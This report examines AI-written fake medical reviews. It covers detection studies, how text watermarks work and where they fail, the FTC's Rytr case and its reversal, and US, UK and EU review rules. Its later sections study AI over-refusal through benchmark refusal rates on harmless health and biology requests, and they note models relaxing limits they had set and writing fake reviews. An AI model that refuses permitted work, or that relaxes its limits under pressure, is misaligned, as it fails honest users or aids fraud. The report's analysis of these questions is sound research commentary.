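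The researchers found the flaws and alerted the platform. They then used login details, browser cookies and session records to find the reviews posted by exploiting them. To identify the impostors, they compared these records with clinics' login credentials and the contact details of hospital and laboratory employees. In the cleaned data, they labelled 14,616 of 181,951 reviews as fraudulent, or about 8%. This method would have missed fakes posted in other ways.

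A clinic can also mislead readers with reviews from real patients if it invites only the satisfied ones to write them. A booking service could prevent this by automatically inviting every patient to leave a review.

The best protection is probably an issuer that gains nothing from good reviews. Shukla proposes that, in the longer term, healthcare organisations or public agencies run systems that confirm a patient relationship while preserving anonymity. A health insurer might also do this, since a clinic would have to submit a false claim to fake a visit. That would not cover cosmetic clinics whose patients pay for themselves, but a card company could confirm those payments.

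Verification would probably reduce the number of honest reviews. Some patients won't trust any promise of anonymity, and relatives who saw the treatment may have no appointment of their own to verify. When half of all doctors have a single rating, losing a few reviews could leave many doctors with none. A platform could keep unverified reviews but label them and exclude them from a doctor's average score.

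### Detecting fakes from their wording

A platform that can't confirm visits could look for signs of fraud in the text. For his dissertation, Shukla trained a neural network on the labelled Indian reviews to do this. Given one fake and one genuine review, it rated the fake as more suspicious 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two simpler methods scored below 66%.

He also hired 200 people in India through an online marketplace, gave each of them 30 reviews and told them that 8–10% were fake. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that 8% of reviews are fake.

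| Who judged the reviews | Fakes caught | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 14.3% | 0.6% | 66% |
| People | 8.7% | 11.7% | 6% |

The network missed six fakes out of seven at this setting. The people did worse than if they had picked reviews at random, which would have made 8% of their flags correct.

Shukla, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Catch Me If You Can*, later tried using GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to detect fakes among 38,048 labelled reviews of physicians. It clearly outperformed older methods such as logistic regression, especially for doctors who had no previous reviews, and seemed to need fewer training examples. The researchers also used GPT-4 to compare the fake and genuine reviews and found, among other differences, that the fakes had better grammar. That clue is probably much less useful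 now that honest patients can have a chatbot correct their writing.

Meng and colleagues' 2025 experiments used fakes from a newer model, ChatGPT o1. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and told the model to write 25 more, varying the length, sounding casual and including some spelling mistakes. The 288 British participants judged all 50. They recognised 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the fakes, and being more confident did not make them more accurate. They tended to distrust highly positive reviews, including real ones.

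The researchers then gave the same reviews to seven leading language models, three times each. The models' accuracy ranged from about 35% to 50%. Grok-3 scored 50% by calling every review real. Together, the seven models recognised only about 9% of the fakes. Newer models may do better, and none of these had special training for the task.

Special training can make detectors much more accurate. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) used six models to produce 78,000 reviews of businesses and services on Google. They used 50 prompts, varied the style, tone and rating, and paraphrased some of the results. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to recognise machine-written reviews. Its F1 score was 99.98% on test reviews from the same collection.

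The detector's score fell on a broader test that included Reddit posts, news articles and film reviews. Its near-perfect result therefore probably depends on training with text from the same models and prompts. A dishonest manager can choose a different model or ask for a different style.

Even a perfect detector of machine writing would miss a fake review that the manager had typed by hand. Shukla's classifiers were at least trained for the right task, since their labels came from evidence about who had posted each review.

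### Watermarks and short reviews

A developer can make machine-written text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one method. Before the model chooses each word or word fragment, a program uses the previous one to divide the vocabulary into marked and unmarked words. It then makes the marked words somewhat more likely. After "friendly", for example, "staff" might be marked and "team" unmarked, but after another word the division would differ.

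Readers see ordinary text. Someone who knows the rule can recreate each division, count the marked words and calculate

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words or fragments checked, g is the number that are marked, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the program marks each time. Text without a watermark should contain about γT marked words, so the top of the formula is how far the count exceeds that number. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies by chance.

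Suppose γ = 0.5 and a 40-word review contains 26 marked words. Chance would give about 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so z ≈ 1.9. A 400-word text with the same share of marked words, 65%, contains 260. Chance would give about 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so z = 6.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 as an example threshold for detecting a watermark, which wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 texts that have none. If 65% of its words were marked, a review would need to be about 178 words long to reach that threshold. The 1,000 real Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged 30 words.

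Lowering the threshold to 1.9 would wrongly flag about 3% of unmarked reviews. Figures in Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) imply that the review platform Trustpilot received about 71 million submissions in 2025. If none of them had a watermark, that threshold would wrongly flag about 2 million.

A stronger watermark can be detected in a shorter text. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, passages of 200 words or word fragments contained about 160 marked ones on average. At that rate, a text of about 45 words or fragments would typically reach the detection threshold. But the method works well only when the model has several good words to choose from. If a patient asks for help describing treatment with adalimumab, the model can't substitute another drug's name to strengthen the watermark.

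European law has made watermarks common. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), AI providers have had to mark generated content in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code recommends using both watermarks and digitally signed metadata. Metadata can travel with a file, but it is lost when someone pastes text into a review form.

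Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermarking method. Claude normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words. The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words, so someone with the key can later check whether the choices match. The company acknowledges that detection works poorly on short samples.

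A review platform may not be able to check reviews for watermarks. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers its detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access, but its key can't be used to detect another company's watermark, so a platform would need a detector from every major provider. People running open-weight models could also leave the watermark out.

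It is hard to test for a watermark without the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The first ten versions of the test detected nothing. A redesigned test found a pattern that was absent from two Claude models then listed as unmarked, but the result was officially inconclusive, partly because the model refused some kinds of request more than others. The redesigned test also required thousands of responses from the model, while a platform has only the text of one review.

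The most serious limitation is that a watermark shows only that a model chose some of the words. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases could be marked as AI output if companies use Claude to tidy or translate them. Simple proofreading may change too few words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries it throughout. If an honest patient writes a review about his psoriasis in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation will be watermarked, while a fake review that the manager wrote without AI won't be.

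### Removal figures from review platforms

Platforms already remove many fake reviews. Business Quarter reports that Trustpilot removed 7.8 million in 2025, 11% of that year's submissions. Automated systems made 91% of the removals, and more than 200 specialists handle complex cases. *Combat AI With AI* (2023) gives older figures for two other platforms.

| Platform | Reviews | Share | What the platform counted |
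|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 7.8 million | 11% | Fakes removed |
| Tripadvisor, 2021 report | Over 2 million | 3.6% | Reviews judged fraudulent |
| Yelp, reported in 2022 | 4.3 million of 19.6 million | 22% | Suspicious reviews filtered from main business pages |

Yelp counted suspicious reviews, which may include honest ones, while the other two platforms counted reviews they had judged to be fake, so these percentages don't show that Yelp had the most fakes. They also don't measure how many fakes each platform missed, how many genuine reviews it removed by mistake, or how many of the fakes came from a language model, and they aren't specific to medical reviews. If Trustpilot removes more next year, the reason could be more fraud or better detection.

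Regulators have begun to ask whether platforms do enough to stop fake reviews. Since April 2025, UK law has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. The company disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

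A platform could estimate how many fake reviews it misses by taking a random sample of published reviews and asking the reviewers for proof of a visit. Some honest patients would ignore the request, so the share of reviews without proof would overstate the share that are fake. But the sample could uncover fakes that removal figures leave out, including any posted through an unnoticed flaw.

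## The dispute over whether makers of review-writing tools should be liable

A review platform can check a review only after someone has written it. Some consumer groups want to hold the company that sold the writing tool responsible too. If that company had to pay when its customers posted stories from invented patients, it would have a reason to find the safeguard that worked best. Opponents reply that the same tool helps honest people write, and that its maker may never learn what customers did with the text.

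In the United States, the main test of these views has been a case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, charged the company in September 2024, banned its review-writing service that December and lifted the ban a year later. No court ruled on the case, because Rytr agreed to both the ban and its removal.

### The tool and the charges

Rytr's subscribers could choose from 43 kinds of writing, such as emails, blogs and story plots. In April 2021, the company began offering "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's complaint, a user picked a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "worried", and a level of creativity. The user then entered a few keywords or a title and received up to three drafts. A $29 monthly subscription allowed unlimited output.

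The form didn't require users to describe what had happened, so the tool made up an account. In one session, a user entered "this roofing company near me" as the name and "called them for roof inspection" as the title. The tool wrote a review by a self-described roofer who had used the company for over two years and had tried many others. The user had not supplied the trade or the two years. Both details make the praise more persuasive, as do the eleven years of psoriasis in the review by Larkfield's invented patient.

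The FTC brought two charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. One was that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces this doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about clothing falsely labelled as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false, but their customers didn't, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible for giving the shops the means to commit fraud.

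The other charge was unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC argued that fake reviews take sales from honest businesses and lead people to waste money, that readers can't recognise them, and that a service that generates unlimited false reviews has no legitimate benefit.

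The FTC's commissioners approved the final settlement by three votes to two. The *Decision and Order* barred Rytr for 20 years from selling or promoting any service dedicated to writing customer reviews, or advertised as doing so. Rytr had already withdrawn the tool, and it neither admitted nor denied the charges. It paid no fine and could keep selling its other writing tools.

### The case for liability

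The majority argued mainly from the tool's design. Because the tool invented important details, its reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them, so its only likely use was to produce fakes. In letters to people who commented on the settlement, the FTC (2024) denied that offering to generate reviews was illegal in itself. It emphasised the combination of minimal input, unlimited output and subscribers who had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews.

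Consumer Reports (2024), a nonprofit that tests products, compared Rytr with Qchex, an online service that let customers create cheques for any bank account number. Qchex didn't take reasonable steps to confirm that customers controlled the accounts, and the FTC successfully sued it for unfair practices. Consumer Reports argued that companies should take precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent, and should do more when a product's design makes misuse likely. Rytr could have limited the number of reviews for one product and watched for abuse, but apparently did neither.

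Consumer Reports also rejected the argument that the reviews were only drafts. Rytr had advertised four easy steps for creating a review, none of which was editing. An honest customer would have had to replace most of the invented details with real ones, which leaves little reason to use the tool. Truth in Advertising (2024), another nonprofit, added that consumers have no financial reason to pay for help with honest reviews. Rytr seemed to aim its marketing at companies and marketers instead.

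Consumer Reports was more cautious about general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington when someone asked for them, praising particular dishes and the decor. Consumer Reports thought the developer should take at least some measures to prevent this. But a chatbot has many more uses than Rytr's review tool, so anticipating every misuse is harder, and a crude restriction would block more legitimate writing.

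### The dissents and the reversal

The two dissenting commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected that the FTC hadn't identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the majority speculated about harm and assumed that users posted drafts without correcting them. Consumer Reports answered that the law also covers practices "likely" to cause injury.

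Consumer Reports seems to be right about the law, but the FTC's evidence was thin. The agency knew which businesses some subscribers had generated reviews for, so it could have searched review sites for matching text. Even a few matches would have made its case much stronger.

Holyoak also argued that an inaccurate draft can be useful. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo might read an invented sentence about reduced shedding, realise that their own dog is shedding more, and warn other buyers. She thought the option to receive three drafts suggested that Rytr expected users to compare them rather than post one blindly.

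She added that Rytr itself had made no false statement to consumers. The FTC used the same doctrine against Sitejabber, a review platform, but it accused Sitejabber of publishing misleading ratings and review counts on its own site, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*.

Ferguson thought that, under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would also be liable. He cited a 1984 Supreme Court decision that the makers of video recorders weren't liable for copyright infringement merely because some people used the machines to copy broadcasts illegally. When a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, he would hold the supplier liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to deceive. He also thought that punishing a company for software that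 helps people write threatened free speech. Consumer Reports replied that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect fraud.

The software industry worried about the precedent the ban would set. In its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), the trade association SIIA pointed out that a customer could write the same fake review with Rytr's email tool. This is a fair criticism, because the ban removed a convenient product but not the model's ability to write reviews.

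By December 2025, Ferguson was chairman of the FTC, and the Trump administration had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. On 22 December, the commission voted 2–0 to cancel the ban. According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a supplier may be liable for providing the means to deceive if it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, offers an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will break the law.

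The commissioners decided that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of these. Large numbers of generated reviews didn't prove knowledge of fraud, since the FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew customers were using the reviews to deceive, or even that anyone had published them. The review-drafting tool also had lawful uses.

The order's evidence for that last point is weak. It cites a paragraph of the complaint as an acknowledgment that people could use the tool to create an editable first draft, but that paragraph says only that Rytr generated detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. Elsewhere in the complaint, the FTC explicitly denied that the tool had any significant legitimate use.

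Holyoak warned in 2024 that settlements let the FTC pursue theories that a court would probably reject. No court reviewed the reversal either, so it's still unclear how a judge would have decided the case.

### A tool that invents medical histories

Suppose a company sells clinics a tool that writes patients' reviews, and Larkfield's manager enters the clinic's name and gets a story about eleven years of psoriasis. The case for liability is stronger here than it was for Rytr, because readers may choose a treatment based on the false details. Holyoak's shampoo example is also less convincing, because an honest patient already knows his diagnosis and would have to correct the disease, its duration and the treatment before posting. A tool that prompted him for these facts first would be more helpful.

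Who buys the tool also matters. A clinic isn't a patient, so a company that sells ready-made patient stories to clinics has good reason to expect deception. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the complaint if Rytr's tool had no legitimate use. He might therefore accept liability in this case, although the seller could claim that clinics use the stories to train staff or test website layouts.

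Ferguson's comparison with pencils doesn't work well for the invented patient, because a pencil doesn't supply the medical details. It works better for the copied chart, because when the manager pastes in Martin Birkett's record, those details come from the user. The FTC's complaint about details unrelated to the input then no longer applies, and the software acts much more like a word processor, even though the result exposes a real patient. Joan Pell's false rosacea comes from the model, so a law against inventing details would help her but leave Birkett to rely on health privacy law.

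Ferguson's argument is harder to dismiss for general-purpose chatbots. Novelists and teachers also ask for patients' stories, and most people who request them never post them as reviews. A developer liable for every story that someone later misused would probably refuse many harmless requests. A duty to take reasonable precautions would give it less reason to refuse them.

### The US rule on consumer reviews

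The reversal didn't change the law for businesses that use fake reviews. Since 21 October 2024, they have been subject to the FTC's Consumer Review Rule, which the agency attached to its *Warning Letter* (2025). Under the rule, a business may not write, create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the service or what they experienced. It also may not buy such a review if it knows or should know that the review is false.

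The rule also bans businesses from offering rewards for reviews on the condition that the reviews are positive or negative. Managers who review their own company must clearly disclose their position. A company can't pretend that a review site it controls is independent, use groundless legal threats to remove criticism, or buy fake followers to exaggerate its influence.

Advertising agencies and people who sell fake reviews can be liable too, according to guidance from FTC staff. Ordinary consumers can't be liable for what they write. The rule doesn't require a website to investigate the reviews it hosts, but a clinic that turns a review into an advertisement is responsible if it knew or should have known the review was false.

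The rule clearly covers Larkfield's invented patient and the review under Joan Pell's name, since she never visited the clinic. The copied chart is less obvious, because Birkett was a real patient and everything the review says about his treatment may be true. The manager would still break the rule by writing the review without disclosing their job at the clinic.

The rule may not apply to companies that make review-writing tools. It bans creating or selling fake reviews, but it defines a consumer review as one published on a website or platform that displays reviews, so a draft that nobody posts doesn't count. If a customer posts the draft, a court would have to decide whether the toolmaker, the customer or both had created the review.

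Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in the 2025 warning letter, and Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) gave the same figure in October 2026. If a court treated each fake review as a separate violation, forty invented patients could cost Larkfield up to about $2.1 million. The rule doesn't allow private lawsuits, so Joan Pell couldn't use it to sue the clinic.

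The FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes them as the agency's first public enforcement action under the rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the FTC announced the letters about 30 minutes after announcing the Rytr reversal. In the template for the letters, the FTC asks any recipient in a "multi-office practice group" to pass the warning on to whoever manages its reviews. This suggests the FTC may have had medical, dental or other professional practices in mind.

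In 2026, the FTC settled with TruHeight, which sells supplements that are supposed to make children taller, over alleged violations of the Consumer Reviews Rule. LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) reports that the government then sued Premium Home Service for civil penalties, and that Illinois added claims under its own consumer laws. Minnesota filed a separate lawsuit at the same time.

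In a broader case, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed in November to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims that it had, among other things, suppressed negative reviews, Newsroom America reported. All of these cases concern businesses that sell goods or services to consumers, not companies that make writing tools.

### UK and EU rules

UK law comes closer to making toolmakers liable. Since 6 April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned businesses from submitting fake reviews or commissioning other people to write them. It also bans offering businesses services that facilitate these practices. A company that marketed clinics a tool for writing reviews from invented patients could well break this ban. It is much less clear whether the ban covers a general-purpose chatbot, because its provider doesn't offer it for that purpose.

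The European Union has specifically banned submitting or commissioning false reviews since 28 May 2022, when changes to its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive took effect. A business that says its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check this. Any business that displays reviews must also explain whether and how it checks them. The directive does not specifically ban helping others produce fakes, so a regulator would probably have to bring a case against a toolmaker under more general rules.

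| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rules in force since | 21 October 2024 | 6 April 2025 | 28 May 2022 |
| Sites that host reviews | No general duty to investigate | Must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes | Must take reasonable steps if they say reviewers are real customers |
| Makers of writing tools | Unclear | Liable if they offer businesses a service that facilitates fakes | No specific ban |
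| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher | Varies by country; at least 4% of turnover in some cross-border cases |

The EU's AI Act has required toolmakers to mark AI-generated text since August 2026. This is a different kind of duty because it applies whether or not anyone commits fraud. It doesn't apply when a system only helps with standard editing or leaves the user's text substantially unchanged. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

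The act also requires some users to tell readers that AI generated a text if it is published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A review of a skin clinic would probably fall outside this requirement. Neither duty involves checking whether a patient exists, so a company could correctly mark the invented patient's story as AI-generated and still help produce a fake review.

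### Options between a ban and no duty

A regulator could require safer designs without banning review tools. For example, a tool could ask the user what happened and write only from the answers. An inspector could test this by entering nothing but a clinic's name and checking the drafts for a diagnosis. Honest patients would lose very little under this rule. A dishonest manager could still type in false histories, but would have to make up each one, so producing hundreds of fake reviews would take longer.

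A notice telling users to correct the draft would be cheaper, but Consumer Reports doubted that it would have made Rytr's tool safe. Limiting how many reviews a tool can produce might help more. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict output when a prompt was clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC declined because it considered the ban broad enough. It later cancelled the ban, so Rytr is now under neither restriction.

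Record keeping could help investigators trace fakes. The 2024 order required Rytr to keep accounts, complaints and evidence of compliance for five years. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, also wanted impact assessments and records of the training data, but the FTC thought these went beyond the scope of the case. Training records would reveal little about a patient the model invented. A count of the reviews each account generated for each business would be more useful. Storing every prompt would provide better evidence, but it would leave a copy of Martin Birkett's chart on the toolmaker's servers.

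A duty to act on known abuse has the best chance of satisfying both sides, since Ferguson and the 2025 order both allow for liability when a supplier has reason to know about a customer's deception. If a review platform reported forty fake reviews praising Larkfield, the toolmaker could search its records for the account that produced them. It would then have to suspend the account or risk liability for later fakes. A company that kept no records couldn't find the account, so the duty would probably have to include some record keeping.

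The two sides would still disagree about what counts as a reason to know. The 2024 majority was troubled by thousands of reviews from one account, but the commissioners who cancelled the order weren't persuaded. Lawmakers could settle this by requiring toolmakers to ask a customer for an explanation above a set number of reviews, such as 50 of the same business in a month. The FTC is considering the responsibilities of intermediaries in another area. In September 2026, Newsroom America reported that the agency was asking for comments on whether to act against ad-optimisation practices that may help impersonation scams.

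None of these duties would work well for an open-weight model that someone runs privately, because its developer can't count the reviews or close an account. Regulators could still apply them to a company that builds a paid review service on such a model, since the company would have customers and records, and would control the form those customers fill in.

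## Whether a model can tell a fraudulent request from an honest one

Where a legal duty depends on what a toolmaker had reason to know, it matters how much a request reveals about the person making it. People who favour refusal think a well-trained model can usually spot a fraud. Their opponents expect that most of the people it turned away would be honest patients.

Suppose two people give a chatbot the same prompt: "Write a five-star review of the Larkfield Skin Clinic. I had psoriasis for eleven years and their cream cleared it in six weeks." One is a patient telling the truth, and the other is the clinic's manager, who has never had psoriasis.

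If a patient writing an honest review and a manager writing a fake one send identical requests, the model gives every possible answer the same probability in both cases. Because it picks words partly at random, it might refuse one and help the other, but it is as likely to refuse the patient as the manager. A more intelligent model would do no better, because the request doesn't show who is typing.

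Asking "Were you the patient?" doesn't help much, since a real patient and a manager posing as one will both answer yes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. This is generally a weakness, but here a model that rejected the manager's claim would have to reject the patient's too.

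The developer is in effect choosing one policy for everyone who sends these words. If 1,000 people send them and 50 are lying, refusing prevents at most 50 fake reviews and turns away 950 patients. That is worthwhile only if a fake review does more than 19 times as much harm as turning away a patient. If the message began "I manage the clinic", perhaps 900 of the 1,000 would be dishonest, and refusing would make sense even if a fake review did only slightly more than a ninth as much harm as turning away an honest user.

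Some researchers are more optimistic about inferring intent. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that safety classifiers become more accurate when trained to summarise the user's goal before labelling a request harmful or safe. This training should help when a request contains clues about intent. But the researchers check the summaries against a reference description of the same prompt, written without seeing who is typing. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), researchers instead paired each query with a scenario before classifying it as benign, malicious or ambiguous. Chatbot users don't have to provide a scenario, and any they do provide may be false.

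A company that builds a service on a model can supply some of the missing context. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, lets such a company tell Claude that its users are often professionals, or to treat everyone as an anonymous member of the public whatever they say about themselves. A review site that had confirmed the patient's appointment could pass that on, and the model could then help him and question the manager, though it would be relying on the appointment record rather than on its own reading of the request.

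### Honest reasons to ask for a patient's review

Some patients find writing difficult, for instance because they have dyslexia or their skin disease affects their hands. Others are writing in a second language. Both groups know what happened and want help with the wording, so a model can usually provide it without inventing anything.

Other honest users do need an invented patient, such as a novelist who may want a glowing review for a story about a crooked clinic. Anthropic's list of ways a model can be overcautious includes refusing to engage with fiction, needlessly assuming bad intent, and judging a request by its superficial features.

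Clinic staff can also have honest reasons to ask for a made-up patient's review. A new receptionist, for example, has to learn to answer an angry review without confirming that its author was a patient, and practising on an invented review is safer than practising on a real one.

People who build fake-review detectors need many fake reviews. Schäfer and colleagues couldn't have trained their detector if every model had refused to write such reviews.

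A model could put "Training exercise" at the top of the trainer's example, or write the novelist's review as part of a scene. Neither person would mind much. The manager could quickly delete the label, but would at least have had to lie about the review's purpose to get it.

### Clues in a single request

Many fraudulent requests are less careful than the one about eleven years of psoriasis. Three kinds of clue seem most useful.

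| Clue | Larkfield fakes it could catch | Honest people it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| The user admits there was no visit ("We open next week and need some reviews") | Generic fake, invented patient, false diagnosis | Novelists, staff trainers |
| The user wants many patients at once ("Forty reviews, different ages, a few typos") | Generic fakes and invented patients, in bulk | Researchers, staff trainers |
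| The user pastes in someone else's chart | Copied chart | Parents and carers |

A request to include typos is especially suspicious, because an honest patient rarely wants them. But a researcher might, as Meng and colleagues did for their experiment.

The false diagnosis is harder to catch than the table suggests. If the manager asks for a review by "Joan Pell, a local teacher", the request mentions no disease and includes no admission of fraud. The model adds the rosacea, so it would have to detect that its own draft makes a medical claim about someone who may be real.

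The manager can also remove all these clues by writing as the patient, asking for one review at a time and putting Martin Birkett's chart in the first person. "I've been on adalimumab since 14 March" reads like an honest patient's request. A model that relies on these clues will therefore catch careless people and first attempts. Those may still be a large share of fraudulent requests, since a manager who has never been refused has had no reason to be careful.

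Sometimes signs of fraud appear only after the model has already helped. To test its latest model, Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios about influence operations, some involving networks of fictitious citizens, and generated ten conversations from each, in which a simulated user gradually revealed the deception. Reviewers found that the model helped with a campaign's legitimate messages but declined to write the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look independent. Across the wider set of long conversations, they also found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

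Organising a political campaign takes many messages, so the model has several chances to stop helping, but Larkfield's manager may need only the first answer. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about a request's end goal earlier in conversations than previous models did, which is probably the more important improvement for reviews.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines a request it could have answered safely. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them.

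The researchers produced such requests in bulk by having a model with few restrictions write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each as five harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten requests were safe. This produced 80,000 requests, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. They also added 600 harmful requests, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by answering everything.

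Researchers tested 32 models, all now old. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the 80,000 harmless requests, and an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49%. The researchers ranked the models by how many harmful requests they rejected and again by how many harmless ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order, so safer models mostly refused more honest users too. Newer models tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors.

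Current models do far better on requests of ordinary difficulty. *XSTest* pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe, and Stanford AIMS lists the test as saturated. In Anthropic's own tests, which span 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests without extra instructions, and 0.34% with the instructions Anthropic adds on its consumer website. Those instructions also cut its unsafe answers to harmful requests from 5.3% to 0.5%. There is still a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but on this test a small increase in refusals came with a large gain in safety.

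Other older tests have also become too easy to be very informative. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. Jordan logged blocks by the providers' safety classifiers separately from refusals by the models. This matters because a developer could train its model not to over-refuse and still turn away honest people with its safety classifier.

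Models still refuse some harmless medical requests. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,920 harmless health requests, written using a similar method, in seven categories, including health privacy. The table gives refusal rates for some of the 30 models tested on the hardest set, which has about 1,000 requests.

| Model | Health privacy | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|
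| GPT-5 | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62% | 50% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 42% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.6% | 0.2% |

These figures look worse than they are. A request entered the hardest set only if at least ten of the 30 models refused it, so the average refusal rate had to be at least 33%. It also needed only four of seven moderating models to consider it harmless, so up to three may have considered it harmful. The differences between models are more informative. Claude and Llama refused health privacy requests more often than health requests in general, while Gemini and Mistral refused them less often. Qwen3-Next's near-zero rate would be impressive only if the model also refused harmful requests, since a model with no safeguards would score just as well.

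Other scientific subjects can set off refusals almost regardless of the request. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test using biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81%, and DeepSeek R1 never. Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time on prompts the researchers classed as benign. Reframing the prompts raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 87%. Developers have special reasons for caution about biology, so such rates are unlikely for reviews of skin clinics, but a model that reacted to medical words this way would refuse patients whatever their purpose.

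Developers can correct some of these mistakes quickly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that the model's filters for cybersecurity, biology and AI development fired on about 5% of a typical user's queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that reduced biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85%. Users should see far fewer of these switches when they ask about symptoms or lab results.

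Such corrections work because a careful reader can see that the request is harmless, as with a question about lab results or OR-Bench's shopkeeper, who mentions owning a shop. In a test made of pairs of identical requests like Larkfield's, however, a model that refused 30% of the managers would also refuse 30% of the patients, apart from chance variation, and training could only change both rates together.

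### Judging the answer instead of the request

If a model can't reliably infer intent, a developer can train it to consider the effects of its answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. An earlier model, o3, had answered a technical question about the current needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. It refused to give the same information when the question began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

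The new training gives each answer a safety score, s, and a helpfulness score, h, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them to get the reward:

r = h × s

A clearly unsafe answer gets no credit, no matter how helpful it is. A polite refusal that offers useful alternatives can score well, because the helpfulness score also counts indirect help.

The researchers compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Because these models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The model whose safety training focused on its own answers was safer when intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Human reviewers found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the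 other model more helpful in 30%. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, but the researchers think these extra failures were probably less serious.

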